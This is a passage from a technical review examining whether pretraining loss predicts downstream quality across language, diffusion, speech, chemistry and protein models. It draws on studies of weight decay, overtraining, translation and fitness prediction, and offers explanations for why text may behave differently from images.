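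Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* with weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Each parameter shrinks by its value times the learning rate times a constant $\lambda$, which developers commonly set to 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.001, this removes 0.01% of each parameter per step.

The team pretrained five groups of models with different values of $\lambda$, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. The table compares the $\lambda$ that gave the lowest pretraining loss with the $\lambda$ that gave the best average on six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

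| Model | Training tokens per parameter | $\lambda$ with lowest loss | $\lambda$ with best results after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the model with the lowest loss was not the best one to fine-tune. Han and colleagues write that the best $\lambda$ for loss differs from the best $\lambda$ for fine-tuning in every model, but the values they list for the largest model are equal. With only one model of that size, we can't tell whether the difference shrinks with scale or the team tried too few values of $\lambda$ to see it.

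Their explanation resembles the argument about the lookup table. They found that stronger weight decay makes a model's internal values easier for a linear classifier to separate and reduces overfitting. Their explanation also fits Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that weight decay didn't shift the curve, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning them.

This deviation occurs close to the best setting, where changing $\lambda$ raises the loss only slightly. Very strong weight decay, with $\lambda$ around 10, could raise the pretraining loss greatly. Loss is therefore still useful for ruling out bad settings, but the experiment shows that, among good settings, the one with the lowest loss may not be the best.

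### Longer pretraining and worse results after fine-tuning

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a case in which more pretraining improved the base model but made the fine-tuned model worse. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, from different points in its training and fine-tuned each to follow instructions, tuning the learning rate separately for each.

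The base model kept improving on every benchmark tested as it trained on more tokens. But after fine-tuning on one set of conversations, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Its overall results were about as good as those of a version pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

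The decline depended on the task. When the team fine-tuned the same model to answer questions about pictures, its score on that task kept improving with longer pretraining, but the model lost more of its earlier abilities.

The decline did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is roughly 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the small model. If the decline depends on this ratio, the larger model would need around 21 trillion tokens to reach the same point. The result may therefore apply mostly to small models trained for a very long time.

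The public copies came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so later copies differed from earlier ones in learning rate as well as in the amount of training text. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues trained new models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run.

They then added random noise to the finished models' parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, which can make perplexity after the noise follow a U-shaped curve as pretraining gets longer. As an invented example, suppose longer training lowers a model's perplexity from 30 to 28 and then to 27, but the noise adds 1, then 2, then 4. The perplexity after the noise is 31, then 30, then 31. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same U shape when the rate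 was high enough.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters each at a range of learning rates. Among copies that reached the same loss on the fine-tuning examples, those trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability.

The researchers measured the angle between the main directions of a model's internal values before and after fine-tuning. At the same fine-tuning loss, models trained with a higher learning rate showed a larger angle. Doubling the step size roughly doubled the angle but less than doubled the improvement in loss, so larger steps changed the original model more for the same improvement.

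Rofin and colleagues connect this to *sharpness*, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. In a direction with curvature $h$, a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta h$. When $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so a high learning rate keeps the network out of very sharp regions. Lowering the learning rate during pretraining lets the network settle in sharper regions, and fine-tuning then does more damage. They caution that nobody has proved this for large language models, because those models use more complicated optimizers.

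Both studies link flatness to better adaptation, but they differ on the effect of longer training. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, extra training made the networks flatter, whereas Springer and colleagues found that it made them more fragile. The learning rate may explain the difference, because a long run whose rate ends near zero spends many steps at low rates. The studies also use different measures, since the trace is the sum of the curvature in all directions and sharpness is only the largest curvature in any direction.

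Overtraining can make some better base models perform worse after fine-tuning, but that doesn't mean better base models usually do. After 1 trillion tokens of pretraining, KEEL scored 60.9 on GSM8K and Chen and Wei's conventional network scored 51.0. KEEL still led after fine-tuning, by 68.8 to 58.7.

### Translation after pretraining on the wrong languages

Loss can also fail to predict quality after fine-tuning, even when it is measured on the final task. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) pretrained a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on web text in English, German, French or Romanian, or in mixtures of these. They fine-tuned copies saved at different points in pretraining to translate from English into one of the other languages.

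To describe how well the pretraining text matched the translation task, they defined an alignment score:

$$A = P_s P_d + 0.7\,P_s + 0.8\,P_d$$

$P_s$ is the share of pretraining text in the source language, and $P_d$ is the share in the target language. For English-to-French translation, an even mixture of the two languages scores 1, and English alone scores 0.7.

With the even mixture, translation quality rose steadily as the amount of pretraining text grew, and a formula based on the logarithm of that amount could predict it. When the model was pretrained on English alone and fine-tuned on a small set of translations, quality sometimes fluctuated or got worse with more pretraining. This happened on BLEU and ROUGE, which count matching words and phrases, and on COMET, which uses a trained network. The cross-entropy on the translation task still kept falling along a power law.

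The experiment doesn't directly test the loss-to-quality relationship, because this cross-entropy isn't the pretraining loss. It is still a reason for caution when forecasters replace general loss with loss on the task, as several of the two-step methods do. Like the loss of autoregressive image models, this cross-entropy doesn't measure how well the model handles its own earlier mistakes.

Isik and colleagues saw this failure only when the pretraining text matched the task poorly, and those models translated worse overall than the well-matched ones. A developer could therefore notice the problem by checking a few translation scores during training, but not from the loss alone. When the fine-tuning set was large enough, pretraining made little difference to translation quality.

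### Reinforcement learning

Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks, receives a reward for good results and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. The fine-tuning research leaves open whether pretraining loss predicts ability after this stage. Springer and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work, and the experiments by Han, Rofin and their colleagues also stopped at fine-tuning.

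Reinforcement learning is one reason to expect loss to predict quality less reliably for language models. Rofin and colleagues note that a model may get too little reliable feedback from reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, the chance that 16 attempts include a success is about 15%. At 10%, the chance is about 81%. Two models with the same average loss could differ this much on the problems used for training, and one would then have far more successes to learn from. This argument is based on how the method works, not on measurements, so it doesn't show how often such differences occur.

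### Text diffusion models

All of the pretrained models so far predict hidden or following tokens, but text diffusion models generate text by a process closer to image diffusion. In the common masked version, training hides a random share $t$ of the tokens, and the network predicts them from the rest. To generate text, the system starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps. The loss for a whole text is

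$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} -\log q(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\right]$$

with $t$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Both this loss and the next-token loss use cross-entropy, but the predictions are different. Suppose that every text is either "yes yes" or "no no", with equal probability. The table shows the loss of a perfect model under four objectives.

| Objective | Loss for the whole text (nats) |
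|---|---|
| Predict each word from the earlier ones | 0.693 |
| Predict one hidden word from the other | 0 |
| Diffusion without the factor $1/t$ | 0.462 |
| Diffusion with the factor $1/t$ | 0.693 |

When only one word is hidden, the loss is zero because the visible word reveals it. For the same reason, the losses in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, where the network is given the text on both sides of a gap, aren't comparable with those of GPT-style models. In diffusion, both words are hidden with probability $t^2$, and each then adds 0.693 nats to the loss. Averaged over $t$, the loss is 0.462 nats without the factor $1/t$ and 0.693 with it, which is the true entropy of the text. As with image diffusion, changing the loss weighting changes the loss without changing the network.

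Even with the correct weights, the numbers match only for a perfect model. An imperfect diffusion model may give a text different probabilities depending on the order in which it fills in the words. Suppose it gives "yes yes" a probability of 0.5 from left to right and 0.1 from right to left, and uses each order half the time. The text's overall probability is then 0.3, or 1.20 nats, but the diffusion loss averages the negative logarithms of 0.5 and 0.1, which gives 1.50 nats.

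The diffusion loss is therefore an upper bound on the quantity that a next-token model's loss measures exactly. If a diffusion model's bound is below the next-token model's loss on the same text, the diffusion model predicts that text better, but a higher bound is inconclusive. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* reports a higher irreducible loss for text diffusion, which could partly reflect the gap between the bound and the true value, so it isn't clear evidence of worse writing.

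The quality of a diffusion model's text can also change, with no change in loss, depending on how many words the model fills in at once. The perfect model in the example always produces two matching words if it fills them in one at a time. If it fills in both at once, it chooses each word independently, so half of its texts are "yes no" or "no yes".

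## Speech, protein and chemistry models

Researchers have trained networks much like language models on tokens that represent speech sounds, the amino acids in proteins, and the atoms and bonds in molecules. These networks also minimize cross-entropy, so they can help test whether written language itself makes loss a less reliable predictor of quality. If loss also predicts quality poorly for proteins and molecules, the more likely cause is the difference between imitating data and performing a task.

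### Speech models that choose the right sentence

In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, Cuervo and Marxer (2024) trained more than 50 models, with 20 million to 823 million parameters, on recorded English without transcripts. A separate network cut the recordings into 40-millisecond slices and assigned each slice to one of 500 sound categories. The models learned to predict the next category. For comparison, the researchers tested Pythia text models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

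Each test question has two versions of a sentence or story, and the model is correct if it gives the right one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. One test pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. Another pairs the true ending of a story with an ending from an unrelated story. The hardest test pairs the true ending with a wrong one that takes common sense to reject.

For both speech and text models, scores rose roughly in a straight line as pretraining loss fell, until they began to level off. This supports claim (b), that quality is predictable from loss within a family. The test is fairly easy, though, because the scores compare probabilities and the loss is also computed from them. The best speech model reached 61.3% on grammar and 56.7% on the hard story endings, while the largest Pythia model reached 80.0% and 76.2%. The speech trend on story endings covers only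 the range from 50% to 57%, so it is weak evidence about whether the straight line would continue to 75%.

Speech models improve much more slowly. A score $Q$ roughly follows a power law in compute, $Q \propto C^{\gamma}$, before it levels off. The last column of the table is calculated from the two exponents.

| Test | Exponent for text | Exponent for speech | Extra compute speech needs to match 10 times more for text |
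|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.066 | 0.021 | about 1,400 times |
| Ending from an unrelated story | 0.039 | 0.025 | about 36 times |
| Ending that defies common sense | 0.046 | 0.017 | about 500 times |

The gap widens as compute increases. To match the gain a text model gets on the grammar test from a hundredfold increase in compute, a speech model would need about 1.9 million times more. Cuervo and Marxer call such extrapolations optimistic, partly because they don't account for the levelling off. They suggest that speech carries less linguistic information per token than text, so a model can take in only about a dozen spoken sentences at once. Even so, loss predicted quality about as well for speech as for text.

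The link between loss and test scores weakened when the encoding changed. To fit more speech into the model's limited input, the researchers merged frequent sequences of sounds into longer tokens, with a vocabulary of 5,000. Loss fell with compute at least as well as before, but the test scores improved more slowly, and the score on the hard story endings didn't seem to improve at all. The researchers have no explanation for this. The result resembles the shift between image tokenizers. It means that a falling loss under a new speech encoding does not guarantee better language skills.

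At every model size, training on synthetic spoken stories also gave better scores on story endings than training on the same number of tokens from audiobooks. The recordings used to measure loss included no synthetic stories, so adding such stories to the training data could raise the scores without a matching fall in the measured loss.

All three tests measure whether the model makes the right choice, not how closely its generated speech resembles human speech or whether a listener would find that speech sensible.

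### Chemistry models and 36 molecular properties

Chemists can write a molecule as a line of symbols for its atoms and bonds. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima trained networks to fill in hidden symbols in these lines. The networks had 60,000 to 204 million parameters and trained on up to 42.4 billion tokens. Held-out loss fell steadily as model size, data or training time increased.

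They then fine-tuned the networks to predict 36 properties, such as toxicity, solubility and the energy of a molecule's electrons. They also trained linear probes, which leave the network unchanged. For each property, they calculated the rank correlation between pretraining loss and prediction error. A correlation of 1 means every drop in loss came with a smaller error, and a negative correlation means predictions tended to get worse as loss fell.

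| What increased | Networks compared | Median correlation after fine-tuning | Negative after fine-tuning | Negative with a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7 | 0.96 | 0 of 36 | 4 of 36 |
| Training data | 5 | 0.50 | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Training time | 17 | −0.46 | 26 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(The paper's text assigns the figure of 26 to the linear probe, but its table of correlations has 22 there.)

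Loss predicted quality well when the networks differed in size. On a test of predicting whether molecules block HIV, the chance that a fine-tuned network ranked an active molecule above an inactive one rose from 60% for the smallest network to 84% for the largest. The correlations were weakest, between 0.32 and 0.39, for six properties that describe the energies of excited molecules. For one of these properties, the error was lowest at about 5 million parameters and slightly higher in every larger network.

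Lower loss did not reliably predict better performance when training ran longer. The researchers saved copies of one 5-million-parameter network during four passes through the data. Average performance on the property tasks peaked before the end of the first pass, although the loss kept falling. From then on, results with fine-tuning mostly levelled off, while results with the linear probe tended to get worse.

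The negative correlations look more dramatic than this because a rank correlation ignores the size of each change. Suppose the untrained network is by far the worst of the 17 copies, the first trained copy is the best, and each later copy is slightly worse than the one before. The correlation is −0.67, even though pretraining helped a lot and the later decline is trivial. A developer could conclude from such a result that the last three passes were wasted, but not that pretraining did harm.

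The 36 properties are also far from independent. Four are closely related measures of a molecule's energy, and all four have a correlation of −0.47 for training time. With only five training-set sizes, a correlation of 0.40 or −0.40 can easily arise by chance.

A falling learning rate, as in the OLMo-1B run, doesn't explain the failure, because the chemistry researchers kept theirs constant after a short warm-up. Unfamiliar test molecules don't explain it either, because the loss on those molecules also fell, which means the networks became better at filling in their missing symbols even though predictions of their properties didn't improve.

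Flatness of the loss didn't reliably predict performance after fine-tuning either. The trace of the Hessian, a measure of flatness that had tracked downstream performance in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, fell throughout training, but its correlation with fine-tuned performance ranged from negative to positive across tasks. Sagawa and Kojima recommend testing checkpoints on a small sample of data from the downstream task.

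Researchers judge these networks by whether their predictions match laboratory measurements or quantum calculations. This study didn't evaluate generated molecules, so it can't show whether a lower loss leads to better ones. It does show that loss can stop predicting how useful a model is in a medium with no written language, at least when the use requires further training.

### Why a better fit can misjudge mutations

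In protein models, a better fit can make predictions worse even without fine-tuning. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists want to know which changes to the chain would damage it. They often train a model on natural sequences and use the probability it assigns to a mutated sequence as an estimate of *fitness*, which is how well the protein functions.

Weinstein, Amin and colleagues (2022), in *Non-identifiability and the Blessings of Misspecification in Models of Molecular Fitness*, examined the assumption behind this method. In standard models of evolution, if a lineage evolves for long enough, the probability of finding it at sequence $x$ approaches

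$$p_\infty(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{\beta f(x)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the logarithm of fitness, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If natural sequences followed this distribution, a model that learned it perfectly would also have learned fitness, up to a scale and a constant. But natural sequences share ancestors, and evolution has not had time to try every sequence that would work. Their actual distribution, $p_0$, therefore reflects family history as well as fitness.

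An invented example, based on one in the paper, shows the effect. A protein has two sites that can change, from A to a and from B to b, and neither change affects fitness. The change to b happened only once, in a lineage that already had a, so the combination Ab never arose.

| Sequence | Share in nature, and probability under a perfect fit | Probability if the model treats the sites separately |
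|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| aB | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| ab | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Ab | 0 | 0.125 |

The perfect model has a loss of 1.04 nats per sequence, and the simpler model has 1.26. But the perfect model gives Ab zero probability, which a biologist would read as fatal, while the simpler model correctly gives it a nonzero probability. The simpler model predicts fitness better because it cannot represent the link between the two sites, and that link is an accident of history.

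Weinstein and colleagues proved that even an unlimited number of sequences can't separate fitness from ancestry without further assumptions. Two proteins may be alike because they share a recent ancestor or because few other designs work, and both explanations can fit the data equally well. They also proved that a restricted model can come closer to the fitness distribution $p_\infty$ than the data distribution $p_0$ does, if the model is better suited to representing fitness than to representing the data. The second proof covers certain simple families of models and doesn't guarantee the same result for neural networks.

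They therefore tested whether existing models predicted the fitness of real proteins better than $p_0$ itself would. Since nobody knows the true $p_0$, they estimated it with a very flexible statistical model that approaches the data distribution as the number of sequences grows. A model that treats every site separately predicted fitness better than $p_0$ in 35 of 37 sets of laboratory measurements, and two neural networks did so in 35 and 36.

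The result was less clear for mutations that cause disease in people. Across 97 human genes, the separate-sites model did better than the estimated data distribution in 31 and worse in 5, while one of the neural networks did better in 46 and worse in 4. The comparison was inconclusive for the remaining genes, perhaps because most have only a handful of known cases.

In a further experiment, the researchers gradually loosened the constraints on a neural network so that it could fit the sequences more closely. On many of the datasets, the fit improved while the predictions of fitness got worse. The original, constrained network predicted fitness better than the estimated data distribution did in 28 of the 37 sets of measurements, and worse in 6.

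This is a stronger failure than the scatter in text benchmarks, because the theory explains it and predicts its direction. The theory applies when the training data differ systematically from what the user wants to know. Lower loss should still help while a model is too crude to represent fitness, but it should start to hurt once the model begins to capture patterns that come from shared ancestry rather than fitness.

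### Larger protein models and more sequences

The models in those tests each learned from one family of related proteins. The same reversal has appeared in larger models that learn from many families. Weinstein and colleagues cite results from ProGen2, a group of protein language models. In those results, as the models grew beyond a certain size, they continued to fit natural sequences better but predicted fitness less accurately.

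In *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) again found that predictions got worse beyond a certain model size, and looked for the cause in the probability that a model gives to the natural, unmutated protein. They report that predictions for most proteins are best when this probability is moderate. If it is extremely high or low, the model gives nearly all mutations similar probabilities, which makes harmless changes hard to distinguish from harmful ones. Larger models tend to give natural proteins higher probabilities, which lowers the loss but can push the probability past the useful range and make predictions worse.

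More data doesn't bring steady gains either. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) compared 14 identically trained models, each using a different yearly edition of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. The models were tested on 213 datasets from ProteinGym, a collection of laboratory measurements of mutated proteins. Their average rank correlation with the measurements was 0.38 in the best year, and it fell between 2018 and 2021 even though the database gained about a billion sequences.

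The average again hid large differences between proteins. For β-lactamase, a well-studied bacterial protein, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to above 0.6 over the years. For proteins with few known relatives, it rose less or fell. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because there was only one training run per year. The comparison also relates quality to the amount of data rather than to loss.

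Laboratory measurements helped far more than extra sequences. When Spinner and colleagues fitted a simple regression to a model's internal values, using measurements for 10% of the mutants in each dataset, the average correlation rose to 0.52. That figure is somewhat inflated because mutations at the same site could appear in both training and test data.

### Generated proteins that work in the laboratory

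Researchers can also judge protein models by the proteins they generate, testing separately whether these resemble real proteins and whether they function. *Adaptive Protein Tokenization* (2026) measures resemblance with gFID, an adaptation of the image measure FID. Of its three models, which have 38 million to 250 million parameters, the larger ones reached lower losses, but the researchers warn that this isn't enough to conclude that they perform better. The gFID score improved when the researchers kept more tokens per protein, but that shows an effect of the encoding, not of the loss.

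Testing whether a generated protein functions requires a laboratory. In *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* (2025), Bhatnagar, Jain and colleagues trained the ProGen3 models, the largest of which has 46 billion parameters and was trained on 1.5 trillion amino acids. They tested generated proteins in the laboratory and found that larger models produced viable ones for a much wider range of protein families. Because they compared models by size, the result supports a link between loss and quality only indirectly.

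This is compatible with the decline in mutation prediction because generating proteins and judging mutations make different demands. In the two-site example, the model that fits perfectly never generates Ab. Everything it generates works because it copies sequences that have survived in nature, so its mistake about Ab shows only when someone uses it to score that sequence. Close resemblance to the data can therefore be enough for generating functional proteins, but it isn't enough for judging mutations that never arose in evolution.

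Further training on laboratory data also improved the fitness predictions of larger models more than those of smaller ones. Size can therefore help predict fitness when training includes measurements of what the proteins do, even though predictions from raw probabilities had got worse.

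## Why text might differ from images and video

Loss can also mislead for protein and chemistry models, which don't use written language. So if loss predicts quality less reliably for text than for images and video, the reason is more likely to be what people want from the models or how researchers test them than language itself. There are five plausible explanations, and several could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

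### People judge pictures by their look and text by its correctness

People usually judge a generated picture as a whole, so a slightly better picture can get a slightly better score. But they usually test a language model with questions it gets right or wrong. If this difference matters, text quality should follow loss closely when people rate text the way they rate pictures, and picture scores should follow loss less regularly when each picture either passes or fails.

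Some of the best evidence on how people rate text comes from early chatbots. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained many versions of Google's chatbot Meena on the same social-media conversations, varying the architecture, size and length of training. Crowd workers marked whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. Each version's score was the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. Perplexity explained 93% of the variation in this score when people chatted freely with the bots, and 94% when the bots replied to 1,477 fixed conversations.

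The workers marked every reply yes or no, so pass-or-fail scoring doesn't by itself make quality irregular. Averaging over many replies can smooth the result, as it does for benchmarks.

*TinyStories* (2023) ran a similar test with a language model as the judge. It trained small models on children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then asked GPT-4 to grade the models' own stories. Across the 25 models with a listed loss, the correlation between loss and grade works out at −0.99 for both creativity and consistency with the story's opening. Differently shaped networks with nearly the same loss also got similar grades. For example, a narrow network with 12 layers had a loss of 1.62, one twice as wide with 2 layers had a loss of 1.60, and both scored 7.20 for consistency. But GPT-4 may favour stories that resemble its own, and the models lowered their loss by learning to predict such stories.

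*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports a test in which people tried to distinguish short news articles written by people from ones written by models. Their accuracy fell towards the 50% expected from guessing as the models grew from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The test compares models by size instead of loss, and it can't detect further improvement once people are only guessing.

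The main counterexample is also a chatbot study. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) pretrained models on Reddit conversations, fine-tuned them, and asked people to compare the models' conversations with Meena's. The table gives perplexity before fine-tuning and the percentage of comparisons each bot won.

| Chatbot | Perplexity | More engaging than Meena | More human than Meena |
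|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 billion parameters | 12.2 | 67% | 66% |
| 2.7 billion parameters | 13.3 | 75% | 65% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, no minimum reply length | 13.3 | 50% | 46% |

The larger model had the lower perplexity but won fewer comparisons on engagement. The smaller model also won 56% of direct comparisons between the two. If the team used about 140 comparisons, as it did for each pair in its preliminary tests, 56% is only 1.4 standard errors from a tie, so that result may be due to chance.

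Reply length has a much clearer effect. The last two rows describe the same network, and requiring replies of at least 20 tokens raised its win rate on engagement from 50% to 75%. As with guidance in image models, how a system produces its output can matter more than a moderate difference in loss. Adiwardana and colleagues kept the method of producing replies fixed in their comparison, which probably strengthened the correlation. When they later tuned that method and added a filter, Meena's score rose from 72% to 79%.

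These results concern the loss on text that people wrote. "Generative perplexity", which measures how well a second model predicts the first model's output, is a poor substitute for that loss. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), the generator with the second-best generative perplexity came last when a language model judged the samples. The judge's rankings had a correlation of 0.67 with people's rankings.

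The pass-or-fail prediction holds only partly for images. In the Stable Diffusion 3 study, the average GenEval score rose smoothly, but scores for some individual skills changed unevenly. The type of score therefore explains some of the apparent difference between media, but the number of skills a score combines also seems to matter.

### Useful abilities make up a small share of the text loss

Meena's developers wanted it to converse sensibly and trained it on conversations. Most language model developers want their models to be good at code, mathematics and scientific reasoning, but web text contains relatively little of these.

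A model trained on web text first learns common patterns, such as grammar, that help it predict almost any document. Later gains depend more on rare patterns, and many of those concern celebrities, forum habits or advertising. For example, an early improvement might lower the loss by 0.50 nats on both web text and mathematics, while a later one lowers it by 0.05 nats on web text but only 0.01 on mathematics. Both losses still fall, but mathematics now improves only a fifth as much for each nat of improvement on web text, so extrapolating from the early models would overestimate later progress in mathematics.

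A passage that is hard for people can add less to the loss than an easy one. A proof may be quite predictable to a model that follows the argument, while even a very good model will keep a high loss on a personal blog, because nobody could predict its names and odd word choices.

If this explanation is right, the loss on well-chosen text should track an ability better than the average loss does. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) tests this by looking for websites on which models with a lower loss have higher benchmark scores. A predictor built from these correlations beat the average loss on seven of eight benchmarks. If the two were equally good, the predictor would win on at least seven about 3.5% of the time.

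The researchers then used the correlations to choose training text. In a larger experiment, they compared training on 3.2 billion selected tokens, repeated to reach 8.2 billion, with training on 8.2 billion unrepeated tokens drawn at random. The selected text gave better results on seven of eight tasks despite the repetition. This supports the claim that some text matters far more than other text for a given ability, but it doesn't show that the link between average loss and ability weakens as models grow.

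### Most of an image is detail that nobody sees

The same argument seems to imply that loss predicts quality less reliably for images than for text. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) starts from the observation that most bits of a digital image describe details people can't perceive. If the bits people can perceive are such a small share of the total, loss should be a poor guide to picture quality.

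*On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains where these details appear in the denoising process. White noise has equal power at coarse and fine scales, but the finest details in a picture are faint, so a little noise hides them. A digit stays readable long after noise has hidden its exact texture. The model therefore learns fine details at low noise levels and overall content at higher ones, and the fine details take up much of the information it must store. *Generative Latent Video Compression* (2025) extends this distinction to video and counts motion as content, because errors in motion greatly affect measured accuracy.

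Nichol and Dhariwal's comparisons showed that loss is a poor guide to quality when researchers train image models on likelihood. But most image generators use a loss that gives less weight to the faintest noise than likelihood does.

Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, put the common losses into one form, which makes the weights easy to compare. (The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is the likelihood bound with its sign reversed.) They describe the noise level by $\lambda = \ln(\alpha^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ are the amounts of picture and noise in the mixture. Up to a constant, every loss they examined is

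$$L_w = \frac{1}{2}\int w(\lambda)\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta - \epsilon \rVert^2\, d\lambda$$

and the losses differ only in the weight $w(\lambda)$. The likelihood bound has $w=1$ everywhere. Predicting the noise with a common "cosine" schedule gives $w = \operatorname{sech}(\lambda/2)$, and a standard flow model has $w = e^{-\lambda/2}$. The table scales each weight to 1 where picture and noise are equally strong.

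| Noise, relative to the picture | Likelihood bound | Noise prediction | Flow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.10 | 20 |

An error under faint noise has a tenth as much weight in noise prediction as in the likelihood bound, and a twentieth as much in a flow model. Esser and colleagues averaged their validation loss over evenly spaced noise levels, so it has the flow weights in the last column. That loss tracked people's preferences well, but it already gave less weight to much of the detail that people can't see. Their autoencoder had also removed some of that detail before training began.

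Kingma and Gao proved that the connection with likelihood is closer when the weight never falls as noise increases, as with flow models. In that case the loss equals a likelihood bound for pictures with noise added, averaged over a range of noise levels. To see this, write $\mathcal{L}(t)$ for the part of the bound that covers noise levels from $t$ up to pure noise at $t=1$. With the weight scaled to reach 1 at pure noise, integration by parts turns the weighted loss into

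$$L_w = \int_0^1 \frac{dw}{dt}\,\mathcal{L}(t)\,dt + w(0)\,\mathcal{L}(0) + \text{constant}$$

The bound for the clean picture, $\mathcal{L}(0)$, is weighted by $w(0)$, which is usually very small. The other terms measure how well the model predicts pictures in which noise has already hidden the finest details.

Kingma and Gao also tested whether this affects quality, using ImageNet at 64×64 pixels and a weight of the form $\operatorname{sigmoid}(k-\lambda)$, which stays near 1 under heavy noise and falls towards zero as the noise gets fainter. A larger $k$ keeps more weight on faint noise and so moves the loss closer to the likelihood bound. As $k$ rose from 2 to 5, FID worsened from 1.68 to 1.94, a larger change than expected from chance, based on Dufour and colleagues' estimates. FID was also worse at $k=1$, at 1.75, so some weight on faint noise is useful.

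Kingma and Gao didn't test whether the weighted loss predicts quality better than likelihood does within a single model family. Their results explain how image loss can predict quality well despite the detail people can't see, but they don't prove that the weighting is the reason.

The reply suggests that irrelevant material is easier to discount in images, not that text has an unusually large amount of it. In images, the noise level roughly separates visible content from invisible detail, but next-token loss has no similar setting that separates a proof from gossip. Developers have to choose the text by subject, as in the website experiment and in Sun and colleagues' validation texts. Image models trained without a denoising loss help test this explanation. The cross-entropy of one such model, Infinity, also correlated strongly with quality, but an autoencoder had already discarded some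 detail from the pictures Infinity learned to predict.

### One text model has many jobs

People ask the same language model to translate, write programs, add numbers and answer legal questions. Each ability may begin to improve at a different loss, and rare ones may need a much lower loss. Most tests of image models cover one kind of output, a picture that looks good and matches a short description.

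If variety is the cause, loss should predict quality more reliably for text models with a narrow purpose, and less reliably for image models given unusual requests. Meena and *TinyStories* fit the first prediction, since the models in both studies wrote the same kind of text they were trained on. Both results also fit the previous explanation, because a narrow training set contains little that is irrelevant to the task.

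One comparison in *TinyStories* helps separate the effect of variety from that of irrelevant text. The researchers also trained networks of the same shapes on stories that came with instructions, such as words to include or a plot to follow. The table compares two shapes with almost equal losses.

| Network | Loss | Consistency with the opening | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, width 1,024 | 1.49 | 7.47 | 6.09 |
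| 4 layers, width 256 | 1.47 | 7.76 | 8.07 |

The grades for consistency are close, but the grades for following instructions differ by 2 points out of 10. The researchers suspect that following instructions depends on attention across the whole text, which a single layer does badly. So even with very simple stories, models that score about the same on one task can score differently on another. But the table lists only one loss for each network shape, apparently from the networks trained without instructions, so the losses of the two networks trained with instructions may have been less similar.

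Skills also improved at different rates within the main experiment. Grammar levelled off before consistency did, and the largest models nearly matched GPT-4 on both but remained well behind it on creativity. Someone tracking only grammar would have concluded that the models had almost stopped improving.

The evidence for images is weaker. Some of the six skills in GenEval improve more steadily than others, as this explanation predicts, but all six concern simple objects and their arrangement. A fair comparison would include rare requests, such as a correct wiring diagram, a readable page of text or a chess position that follows from given moves. Image models might then look as irregular as text models. Users already ask protein models for things that the training data represent badly, so the problem isn't limited to written language.

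Variety can explain why different tasks have different curves, but not why some curves are irregular, since forty-six tasks could each improve smoothly at their own rate. To explain the jumps and reversals, we also need details of the individual tasks, such as two competing rules in a prompt or an answer that needs many correct steps.

### Text models go through more training after pretraining

People rarely use a language model until developers have fine-tuned it and, in many cases, applied reinforcement learning. If these stages create differences between models that pretraining loss doesn't capture, that loss should predict the base model's quality well but the finished model's quality poorly.

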